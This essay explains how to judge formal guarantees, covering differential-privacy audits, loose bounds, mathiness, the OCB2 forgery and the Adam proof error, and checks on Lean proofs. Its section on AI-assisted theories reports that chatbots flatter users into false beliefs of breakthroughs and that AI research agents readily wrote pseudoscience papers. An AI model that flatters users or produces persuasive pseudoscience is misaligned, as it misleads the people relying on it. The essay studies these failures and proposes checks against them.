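People can plausibly deny their survey answers when ε is 1, but they have almost no protection when ε is 14. A small change in ε makes a large difference because ε is an exponent. The values also add up, so eight surveys with an ε of 1 can reveal as much about a person as one survey with an ε of 8.

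Organisations have published a wide range of values of ε. For the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts, the US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61, which makes e^ε about 330 million. It had tried 12.2 in a test release, and raised the figure after users asked for more accurate statistics. That explains why ε is not smaller, but it does not show that 19.61 protects people well enough. In the Bureau's favour, the total describes the worst case for someone who combines all the statistics, and each statistic used only a small part of it.

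Apple's published values include 2 for types of health data, 4 for emoji and 8 for word suggestions, and Apple limits how often a device contributes each day. It explains how the limit works but not why these values are low enough. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the code in Apple's desktop system and found that the total could reach 16 a day. The allowance renewed daily, so the total could reach 112 in a week.

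ε is only an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, so a large ε is not evidence of a leak. *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) reports that a standard attack did hardly better than guessing against an image classifier whose ε was above 5,000. All the evidence of protection in that case came from the test, and the theorem added none. A company with a large ε should therefore present its test results as the evidence and not call the protection mathematically guaranteed.

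### The dispute over "Privacy for Free"

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one from which a model can learn nearly as much. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, claimed that this also protects the people in the original data, without the loss of quality that differential privacy brings. They supported the claim with a theorem and experiments, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Carlini and colleagues then traced several of the paper's numbers and found serious faults.

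The experiments used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given image was in the original data. The score, called the attack advantage, is twice the amount by which the attacker's success rate exceeds 50%. As a baseline, Dong and colleagues kept a random 1% of the images and discarded the rest. They reported an advantage of 92.8% against this baseline and about 1.1% against condensation.

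But Dong and colleagues had measured the two differently, and disclosed that they varied the setting "a little bit". They tested condensation on all the images, and the baseline on a small set, half of which it had kept. When Carlini and colleagues tested the baseline on all the images, the attacker's advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%, since an attacker can learn almost nothing about images the baseline discarded. The margin of error for condensation was 1.2 percentage points, so the experiment did not show that condensation protected privacy any better than throwing away 99% of the data.

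They also reported an "empirical" ε of 2.30 and used it as a guarantee. To get it, they ran an attack, divided its rate of correct detections by its rate of false alarms, and took the logarithm. With a large enough sample, such a measurement can show that ε is at least a certain size, but it can't show that ε is no larger, because a better attack might do more damage. The measurement is also an average, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. To show this, Carlini and colleagues built two datasets that differed in one image, which was one of only two in its class. An attacker could tell every time which dataset a model came from.

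The theorem covers a simplified form of condensation, which shifts all the starting images by the same amount so that their average matches that of the original data. Suppose three starting images have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at some pixel, with an average of 0.5. If the average in the original data is also 0.5, the method returns these values unchanged. When the starting images are a random sample of the private ones, the two averages are nearly equal, so the "synthetic" images are almost exact copies of private images.

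The proof also assumes that training picks each possible model with a probability proportional to e^(−L), where L is the model's total error on the training data. Choosing a model this way is already a well-known way to achieve differential privacy, provided that no single example can contribute too much error. The assumption therefore contains most of the conclusion, and nothing suggests that ordinary training satisfies it.

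Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but later work gives their idea limited support. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested condensation on mislabelled images, which models tend to memorise. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their attack detected 18% of the images that had been in the data when condensation started from private images. Starting from random noise instead reduced this to 0.24%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 73%.

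Zhao and Zhang also found condensed images that passed the membership test while looking almost identical to private ones, so even a low attack score can mislead. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger attack on newer condensation methods. The attack infers membership and reconstructs images, but the paper counts an image as recovered if the original model assigns it to the intended class. This is a weak standard, since a generic picture of a cat could meet it.

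### Refuting an epsilon by measurement

If a method has the ε its makers claim, no attack can have a ratio of correct detections to false alarms much above e^ε, so an attack that exceeds this limit refutes the claim. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this test in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) to audit backpropagation clipping, a new training method. Its makers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21 and a δ of one in 100,000, which was about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

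Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard set of digits and another 100,000 on that set plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had seen the extra image if its error on that image was below a fixed threshold. This produced 174 false alarms in the first group and 4,922 correct detections in the second. The claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 would allow only roughly 215 correct detections for that many false alarms, since e^0.21 is about 1.23. After allowing generously for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

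The cause was a mistake in the code. Training handles the images in batches of 4,096, and the program divided by the batch size one extra time when it calculated how much noise to add. This made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the program. Tramèr and colleagues credit them for releasing their code, without which the audit would have been much harder.

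The audit used 200,000 models, but about 1,000, or eight hours of computing on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later technique whose estimates come close to the true leakage on standard benchmarks. But an audit that finds no violation does not prove the claim, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible image and auditors can try only some of them.

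### Correct bounds that say nothing

A constant can be properly derived and still leave the guarantee empty. Machine learning has many theorems that limit a model's error on new examples. One of the simplest considers N possible models and n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model's true error exceeds its error on the training examples by more than

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

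For a single model fixed in advance, 50,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives about half a percentage point. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each is one of 2^32,000,000 possible models, so ln N is about 22 million. The formula then gives 14.9, which guarantees that the network's error is at most 1,490 percentage points higher on new examples than on the old ones. Because no error rate can exceed 100%, this is true of any network, including one that guesses at random.

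More refined theorems can give tighter bounds. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained bounds of about 16% to 22% for networks whose actual error on a simple task with handwritten digits was about 3%. Those bounds exclude some possible error rates, but a direct test is more informative. With 10,000 examples that were not used in training, the formula for a single model applies and gives a margin of only 1.2 percentage points. A reviewer should therefore calculate an error bound with the real numbers and compare the result with such a test.

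Cryptographic reductions can become uninformative in a similar way. Cryptographers measure security in bits, where n bits means that the best attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. A reduction turns an attack into a method for solving a hard problem, and it is loose if that method takes much longer than the attack. A well-known example is the reduction for full domain hash, a way of signing messages with RSA. The signer converts the message into a large number with a public scrambling function, called a hash, then applies a secret RSA operation to the number.

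In the original proof, the solver embeds the hard problem in one of the hashes that the attacker computes, and succeeds only if the attacker forges the signature for that hash. An attacker who takes 2^k steps can compute up to 2^k hashes, so the solver may need about 2^k attempts of 2^k steps each, or 2^(2k) steps in total. With a 2,048-bit key, the RSA problem is believed to take about 2^112 steps, so the proof rules out only attackers who take fewer than 2^56 steps. A thousand processors that each perform a billion steps a second could perform that many in a day.

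Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof in 2000, which loses a factor of roughly the number of signatures the attacker has seen. For a billion signatures, or about 2^30, it guarantees 112 − 30 = 82 bits of security. Guaranteeing the full 112 bits would require an RSA problem with 142 bits of security, which means a key longer than 3,072 bits.

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made such losses a central part of their criticism of "provable security" in a series of papers that began in 2004. They objected that cryptographers recommend a scheme because it has a proof, and then use keys so short that the proof guarantees very little. Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied with an essay defending rigorous proof as the foundation of cryptography. Other defenders point out that a loose proof still rules out many design mistakes, and that calculating the loss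 encourages better schemes. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who introduced full domain hash, drew attention to its loose proof in 1996 and designed a replacement, PSS, whose proof loses almost nothing.

Nobody has found an attack on full domain hash that exploits the gap, so its security may well be close to 112 bits. But in 2011 Menezes, with Sanjit Chatterjee and Palash Sarkar, described a case where an attack does exploit such a gap. Suppose a million people each have a secret 80-bit key for marking messages as genuine. An attacker collects everyone's mark for the same message, then tries keys one by one and compares each result with all the marks at once. A million is about 2^20, so the attacker can expect to find somebody's key after about 2^60 attempts instead of 2^80. The proof for many users loses exactly this factor, so a company that ignored the loss would promise its customers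 80 bits of security when they had only 60.

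## Judging new terms and notation

Readers cannot begin the earlier checks if a claim is written in terms that only its author uses. Every technical field has had to invent some terms, though, and a new one is justified if readers can replace it everywhere with its definition, it distinguishes cases that older terms do not, and at least one result uses it.

### The replacement test

Here is an invented sentence in a common style:

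*The assistant stays aligned because its axiological coherence, Ω = R/(1 + H), never falls below the emergence threshold, where R is its value resonance and H its recursive entropy.*

A reader who replaces "axiological coherence" with its definition gets "value resonance divided by one plus recursive entropy". The author defines neither of these terms and gives no value for the threshold, so the guarantee is only that some number never falls below some other number, which is as empty as the brochure's claim about the lift's "safety integrity function".

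Suppose the author then fills the gaps. R is the share of 1,000 test requests that the assistant answers as it did on the day of its release, H is the share on which it contradicts itself when asked twice, and the threshold is 0.9. An assistant with 960 unchanged answers and 20 contradictions scores 0.96/1.02, or about 0.94, and passes. The claim is now definite, but putting the definition in place of the term shows that the word "because" is unjustified. An assistant that explained how to make a poison on its first day, and still gives the same explanation, can get a perfect score of 1. The term also fails the other two conditions, since "consistency" already covers what it measures and no result depends on dividing by 1 + H. The new term adds only the word "axiological", which means "concerning values" and suggests that the assistant has good ones.

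"Differential privacy", which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, meets all three conditions. Readers can replace it with its definition, the e^ε limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. It also separates cases that the older word "anonymous" does not. Suppose a firm publishes the exact average salary of its ten employees, £40,000, and then the new average, £41,000, after one more person joins. Neither figure contains a name, but anyone can work out that the newcomer earns 11 × 41,000 − 10 × 40,000, or £51,000. Exact averages fail the definition for every ε, because an average of £41,000 is certain with the newcomer's record and impossible without it. Averages with the right kind of random noise pass. Finally, many results use the term, including the result that no later processing of a published output can increase its ε unless it uses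 the original data again.

Even this name can mislead, because it also covers methods with a very large ε. A reader should replace each use of the term with its definition and the actual value of ε.

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer contrasts two terms from growth theory. He praises Robert Solow for tying the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to machines and buildings that people can see. He criticizes Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott for adding an input to production called "location", which he says has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe. They also assumed that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents. Replacing the word with "a fixed amount per resident" makes the assumption easier to question, and Romer asks whether one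 more retiree of 70 adds as much location as one more child of 5. Romer was a leading advocate of a rival theory, but readers can check his objection without taking a side.

### Familiar words with new meanings

An author can also mislead readers by giving a technical meaning to an ordinary word. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call this a suggestive definition, because the word brings in associations that nobody has argued for. Papers on algorithmic fairness, for instance, have used "fairness" and "opportunity" for simple statistics about a model's predictions. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that policymakers who read such papers will think it is easy to build ethical requirements into software. The words "safe", "aligned" and "robust" can mislead readers of a safety guarantee in the same way.

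Their clearest case is "internal covariate shift". The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks, said the technique worked by reducing this shift, a change during training in the distribution of signals inside the network. It never specified how to measure the change, so nobody could check whether the explanation was true. A later paper nevertheless described the shift as a well-known reason deep networks are hard to train. The name added to the confusion because "covariate shift" already had a narrower meaning, a change in the inputs while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Batch normalisation did work, so a bad explanation doesn't prove that the method is bad.

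### Deleting the equation

Notation can be tested in a similar way, by deleting the equation and seeing whether any inference is lost. The formula for a safe following distance passes, because without it nobody could calculate that a car needs 40.5 metres. A quicker check is whether every term has the same unit, since a formula that adds metres to seconds is wrong whatever its symbols mean. The following-distance formula passes this check too, because speed multiplied by time gives metres, and so does speed squared divided by braking deceleration.

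Some equations pass only if somebody supplies a missing measurement. Lipton and Steinhardt criticise one in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for assuming that a single number can represent intelligence. The equation is

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is a system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" applied to improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement. In words, intelligence grows faster with more effort and less resistance. The equation seems to support stronger conclusions. If the system does all the work itself, so that O equals I, and R stays constant, then intelligence doubles at regular intervals. But this depends on the scale. A system that scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years is growing explosively, while on a scale that counts doublings the same system scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady growth. Until someone specifies how to measure intelligence,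 the equation cannot show which description is right.

In other cases the equation adds only false precision. In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by more than 2.9013 to 1. They took the number from equations that describe the motion of a heated fluid. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) criticises this work and proposes a five-point checklist for anyone who wants to apply such equations to people. It quotes the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, whose mocking 1972 recipe for such research was to copy the easier parts of a mathematics textbook without worrying whether the formulae have any bearing on human behaviour. The journal later withdrew the mathematical part of the 2005 article, which removed the famous ratio but little else, since the survey data remained.

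Romer calls the general pattern *mathiness*, a mixture of words and symbols that "leaves ample room for slippage" between the two. One of his examples involves correct equations. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll had proved that growth settles at a rate γ, but the proof relied on an assumption that was hard to justify. They offered an alternative in which new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate β, and called the two "observationally equivalent". In a simplified version, growth after T years is γ(1 − e^(−βT)). If T goes to infinity while β stays fixed, growth approaches γ, however small β is. But with β at one in a million per year, growth after a century is only about a ten-thousandth of γ. Economists observe growth at particular dates, so they could easily tell the two apart. The deletion test is not enough here, because the equations do support an inference, but it differs from the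 one in the text. The reviewer has to compare the two inferences, as in the first check.

Lipton and Steinhardt found mathiness in machine learning too, including in their own work. One of Steinhardt's papers discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the paper's algorithm. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, included a convergence theorem for convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, but it focused on non-convex problems. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam remained popular, presumably because people hadn't chosen it for the theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

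Mathiness is also an easy accusation to make. Romer drew on a critique of Thomas Piketty's work by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, and Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* replied that the mathiness was in Krusell and Smith's paper. A reviewer should therefore leave out the label and point to the undefined word or missing inference, which the author can address.

### Evidence that mathematical form impresses readers

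Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each of them rated the quality of two published studies from their abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. One study was about how a foraging people share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

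T_PP = T₀ − fT₀d_f² − fT_Pd_f

Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. The last column of the table gives the average rating with the equation minus the average rating without it.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
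| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is modest relative to the spread of individual differences, which was typically about 21 points. The results for mathematics and medicine are compatible with no effect. General experience did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suggests that a lack of mathematical skill makes nonsense hard to detect, but notes that the experiment did not test this and that the groups may differ in other ways.

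There seems to be no direct replication, and similar experiments have had mixed results. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive, but Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen could not reproduce the finding in 2018. The evidence for jargon is somewhat better. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred explanations that included an empty label for the phenomenon, and in which people without advanced training preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience.

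Form can also sway experts. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a randomised trial, lengthened reviews of scientific papers without adding anything useful, and the average score that evaluators gave the reviews rose from 3.73 to 4.29. The trial didn't test equations, but machine learning researchers have long suspected that they have the same effect. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers. *From Zero to Hero* (2023), a spoof, presents software that makes simple equations look complicated for the same purpose.

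### AI-assisted theories since 2025

Impressive notation used to take effort to produce, so there was less of it. In 2025 a growing number of people came to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a scientific breakthrough. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, written for these people, eggsyntax described the usual circumstances. The conversation has lasted more than eight turns, or the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. The person has not published peer-reviewed research in the field, which is often physics, mathematics, computer science, AI, cryptography or consciousness, or a mixture of them. The theory has new terminology and often uses words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence".

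Flattery keeps the process going. The chatbot may tell the person that the idea is brilliant, they are not crazy, and even their doubts show the idea is valid. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Someone who knows little about a chatbot's weaknesses has some reason to trust this praise, because the chatbot plainly gets a lot of science right.

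AI agents will also write papers supporting pseudoscience. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven AI research systems 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as one for a perpetual motion machine, and told them to do research in support of each. They almost never refused, and their average time per paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes. An AI judge scored each paper on its quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness. "Resistance" is 100 minus the average of the three scores, and no system exceeded 27.4. This partly measures obedience, since the systems were told to support the claims, and GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model inside six of the seven systems. The differences between subjects are more informative. The systems softened or changed mathematical and mystical claims more often than claims in physics, engineering and earth science. The researchers' explanation for the mathematical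 claims is that a system can check them by calculation, whereas physics has many formulas but few quick ways to refute a claim.

Forums have responded by screening submissions. LessWrong, a site with much discussion of AI safety, forbids first-time writers to submit any AI-written text. Its original policy required established users to vouch for everything in such text and spend at least one minute on every 50 words. A stricter version from 2026 requires them to put AI text in labelled blocks, and LessWrong now automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, whoever submits them. The site lists rejected posts with reasons but does not seem to publish totals. In a discussion of the policy, a moderator mentioned about a dozen obviously AI-written submissions a day.

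The EA Forum (2026), a site for the effective altruism movement, automatically labels posts according to an AI detector's score. It previously relied on writers to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial help and others hid a great deal. SocArXiv, an archive of social science papers, has stopped accepting almost everything. Cohen (2026), who helped draft its new policy, explains that they wanted to keep out "slop" without spending too much time on each paper. All these rules save moderators' time, but a detector measures who wrote the sentences, not whether a theorem in them is sound.

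### Asking a fresh AI model

For people who suspect that a chatbot has misled them, eggsyntax proposes a quick check. They open a new account with a leading model, or turn off its memory, and decide in advance how much weight to give its answer. They then attach a description of the project without saying it is theirs, and ask whether it is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and how likely each assessment is to be right. eggsyntax advises against taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably generate arguments for dismissing it. The next step is an experiment that could refute the idea, though eggsyntax notes that this doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics.

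Commenters found weaknesses in both steps. One tried the prompt on their own draft, which they described as crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it warmly, while GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. Eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. Another commenter got a model to classify a long machine-written text as the work of a crank, but only after telling it to filter out spam from cranks, an instruction that suggests the answer. These were all 2025 models, so the ranking is out of date, but the influence of the prompt's wording is a reason for caution with any model.

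The second objection was that requiring a hypothesis and an experiment is too narrow, because scientists also collect observations, build instruments and find simpler ways to derive known results. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that mentioning the exceptions would give every misled reader an excuse. Many of the theories eggsyntax had seen failed at a more basic level, for example by adding quantities with different units.

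A reviewer of a formal guarantee can get more useful answers from a fresh model by asking it to find the first undefined term, or a sum of two quantities with different units, than by asking for a general verdict. The reviewer can check either answer against the text but would have to take the verdict on trust.

### Why unusual language proves little

New fields need new words, and "differential privacy" must have looked odd to people who met it in 2006. Familiar words can do more harm than new ones, because readers don't think to ask what they mean. InstaHide, for example, introduced almost no new terms and made its false claim with the established term "indistinguishable". Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that strict writing standards could keep out original ideas, which are more likely to be unusual and speculative. They would rather people publish an idea without following their advice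 than not publish it.

Outsiders often write unconventionally because nobody has taught them the conventions. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with hardly any proofs. Other mathematicians had shown no interest. Hardy recognised some of the formulas as known results, proved a few others with difficulty, and concluded that the rest were probably the work of a mathematician of the highest class. The letters were strange in style, but Hardy could test the formulas because they were definite.

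Using AI doesn't show whether a guarantee is sound either. Eggsyntax added a note to the post rejecting the view that an AI model's involvement discredits an idea. That view is harder to defend now that AI systems prove major theorems and AI agents have written the millions of lines of proof about Signal. An author with a sound result can have a chatbot restate it without the new terms, and a reviewer can then apply the other checks to the restatement.

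## Checking the proof

Once the reviewer knows what a theorem states and assumes, they can check its proof. Mathematicians still write most proofs for other people to read, and experts can miss a mistake in one for years, even when a security standard depends on the proof.

### A broken encryption standard

OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that outsiders can neither read them nor change them unnoticed. It builds on a block cipher, such as AES, which uses a secret key to scramble data one fixed-size block at a time. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 with a proof that it is secure if the block cipher is, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) then showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge messages. Their attack needs only one genuine encrypted message of a suitable form, works with any block cipher and always succeeds.

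Let E be the block cipher with its secret key, and let ⊕ combine two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. Combining with the same block twice therefore changes nothing. For each message, the sender encrypts a fresh public number to get a secret block L, and derives masks 2L, 4L, 6L and 12L from it, using an arithmetic in which 2L ⊕ 4L = 6L. Finally, let ℓ be a fixed public block that records the length of a full block. A message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, becomes

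C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁), C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ), T = E(12L ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂),

where T is a tag that the recipient recomputes to detect forgeries. A message of only one block, M₁, becomes

C₁ = M₁ ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ), T = E(6L ⊕ M₁).

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is ℓ and whose second block, M₂, the attacker knows. Its C₁ is 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ).
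2. The attacker sends the recipient a one-block message with the same public number, the ciphertext C₁ ⊕ ℓ and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.
3. The recipient decrypts the block by combining it with E(2L ⊕ ℓ), which leaves 2L ⊕ ℓ.
4. The recipient computes the tag this block should have, E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ), which equals E(4L ⊕ ℓ). This is also what M₂ ⊕ C₂ equals, so the recipient accepts the forgery.

An attacker who learns what the recipient decrypted can also work out L, and can then forge messages with almost any content.

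The first part of the published proof showed that the masked block cipher behaves like an ideal component, provided that a mask used on both sides of E, as in the first block of a long message, is never also used on only one side, as in the last block. The second part showed that OCB2 is secure if its components are ideal. In a talk, Minematsu (2018) traced the mistake to the step that joined these parts, which the 2004 paper covered only briefly. The attack uses the mask 2L on both sides of E in step 1 and on one side in step 3, so the first part of the proof doesn't apply. As with Wi-Fi encryption, one result depended on a condition that nobody had established.

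Many cryptographers had studied OCB2 by then, and a 2013 paper claimed to prove it secure under weaker assumptions. Inoue and Minematsu noticed the problem while rereading the original proof for educational purposes. They believed the design was sound, so they first tried to repair the proof. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had also found ways to decrypt messages. The committee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced a "major weakness" in January, and ISO (2020) removed OCB2 from the next edition. Applying the mask on both sides of E in the last block, as in the other blocks, repairs the design with almost no extra computation, and the proof then works.

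### The convergence proof for Adam

The mistake in the proof about Adam, the popular training method, is simpler. Training a neural network means adjusting its numbers in small steps, and the slope of the error shows which way to move. Adam divides each slope by the square root of a running average of recent squared slopes, so it takes steps of similar size whether the slopes are large or small. The 2015 paper that introduced Adam claimed to prove that, on convex problems, its average error approaches that of the best fixed choice.

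Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, pointed out that the proof assumes the effective step size never grows. It can grow, because a large slope counts for less and less in the running average over time. In their example, x is a single number between −1 and 1, and the slopes repeat in a cycle of three. If the slopes are 3, −1 and −1, the errors in one cycle add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves x left by 3 units and right by 2, so it heads toward −1. The table shows what Adam does once the pattern has settled, if the running average gives the newest squared slope a weight of 0.9 and the previous average 0.1.

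| Slope | Running average of squares | Divisor | Movement of x, in units of the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | 1.05 left |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | 0.76 right |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.97 right |

The moves to the right add up to 1.73, so x drifts to 1, the worst possible choice.

Reddi and colleagues proved that a similar example exists for every fixed setting in the usual range, including the running averages with much longer memory that people normally use, though the large slope may have to be larger and rarer. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the result to all settings, with no slope steeper than 3, and to several of Adam's relatives. So a company that used Adam's original theorem to guarantee that its training would converge would be making a false claim.

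Reddi and colleagues also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which uses the largest running average so far. In the example, the divisor then stays at 2.86, the two moves to the right shrink to 0.35 each, and x goes left as it should. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the AMSGrad proof was also faulty. It treated certain settings as equal when they were not, as the original proof for Adam had done. Tran and Le supplied a new proof.

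### Tests that don't require following every line

A reviewer who can't follow a whole proof can still test it on extreme cases. In OCB2, writing down the masks used for a one-block and a two-block message would have exposed the clash. For Adam, two slopes are enough. After a slope of 3 and then one of −1, the divisor falls from 2.86 to 1.31, so the effective step size has grown. The reviewer has to pick the right step to test, and good candidates are those that apply an earlier result without checking its conditions or explain in one sentence why two parts fit together.

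A reviewer can also test a proof against known counterexamples to its claim. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces states that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, recall that Euler had no formal way to exclude a picture frame, for which the result is 0, or a cube with a cavity inside. If the cavity is also a cube, all three numbers double and the result is 4. Any proof that claims to cover all such solids must therefore contain a mistake. The reviewer can find it by applying the argument to the picture frame one step at a time until a step fails.

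The same idea shows whether a proof uses each of its assumptions. The lift proof needs the rule that Start works only when the door is shut, and uses it at one point in the induction. If a proof of the lift's safety never used any rule about Start, it would also apply to a lift that can start with its door open, where its conclusion is false. The reviewer can drop each assumption in turn and look for a step that fails. If no step fails, either the theorem is true without that assumption, which is harmless, or the proof is wrong. A counterexample to the theorem without the assumption shows that the proof is wrong.

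These tests can expose a flaw in a proof, but passing them doesn't show that the proof is correct. Experts missed the flaw in OCB2's proof for 14 years, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong after an afternoon of checking extreme cases should not be too confident that a proof is sound.

### Compiling a machine-checked proof

A proof assistant would have stopped both mistakes, provided the definitions were faithful. To apply an earlier result in Lean, the author has to prove that its conditions hold, and nobody could have proved that OCB2 respects the rule about masks or that Adam's step size never grows. The reader still has to check that the proof assistant really accepted the proof.

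Kevin Buzzard's Xena post lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. The first, whether the formal statement matches the announced one, belongs to the first check in this sequence. The others are whether the code compiles, which axioms or unfinished steps it depends on, and whether it has been checked with tools designed to catch dishonest proofs.

Compiling means having Lean process the code from beginning to end. Lean turns the author's instructions into a complete proof in a very simple language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that the software that constructs the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. People can therefore use AI to write proofs without having to trust the model.

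Compiling a proof can be harder than it sounds. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has about 13 million lines. He put the code in a sandbox, because compiling unfamiliar code can run programs that delete files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The proof compiled after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

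### Unfinished steps and added axioms

Lean code that compiles may still have gaps, because users can write "sorry" in place of a proof they don't yet have. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. With "sorry" in place of its proof, people can still rigorously derive results that depend on it. This is reasonable for any open problem as long as readers know which results are conditional.

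An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as uncontroversial, but authors can add their own. An engineer might honestly record an assumption by adding "the brake never slips", but a careless or dishonest one could add "the controller is safe" and then prove the controller safe in one line. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that the command also reveals any "sorry", because Lean records the gap as part of the proof.

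A theorem that uses only the standard axioms can still be conditional, because an author can include an unproved claim as a condition of the theorem. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a computer science paper written largely by AI agents, includes disclosures that a reviewer could use as a template. It uses only the standard axioms, names the few cited results that the agents also formalised, and states that deductions using other cited results take them as conditions. It also lists where the Lean statements differ in form from the text, for instance by giving an explicit constant where the text gives only a rate of growth. The human author reports reading the full main text and checking the main Lean definitions and statements.

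### Tools for dishonest proofs

The ordinary compiler and the list of axioms work well for authors checking their own proofs. But an author who wants to deceive can include Lean code that runs during compilation and interferes with the checking.

The Lean developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to the package index Reservoir, the reviewer supplies a file with the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the author supplies a separate file with the proof. Comparator checks that the second file proves the statement in the first and uses only those axioms. It can also pass the proof to nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

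*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, shows why a reviewer needs several checks. It presents seven short files that all compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number. Listing the axioms exposes two of these six, and running the proof through the kernel again exposes a third. The other three give familiar symbols or words a different meaning, so they pass every automatic check, including the nanoda checker, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

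### The soundness bugs of 2026

All these checks rely on the kernel. A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a false statement, and one false statement is enough to make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. In 2026, people using AI found several such bugs in Lean.

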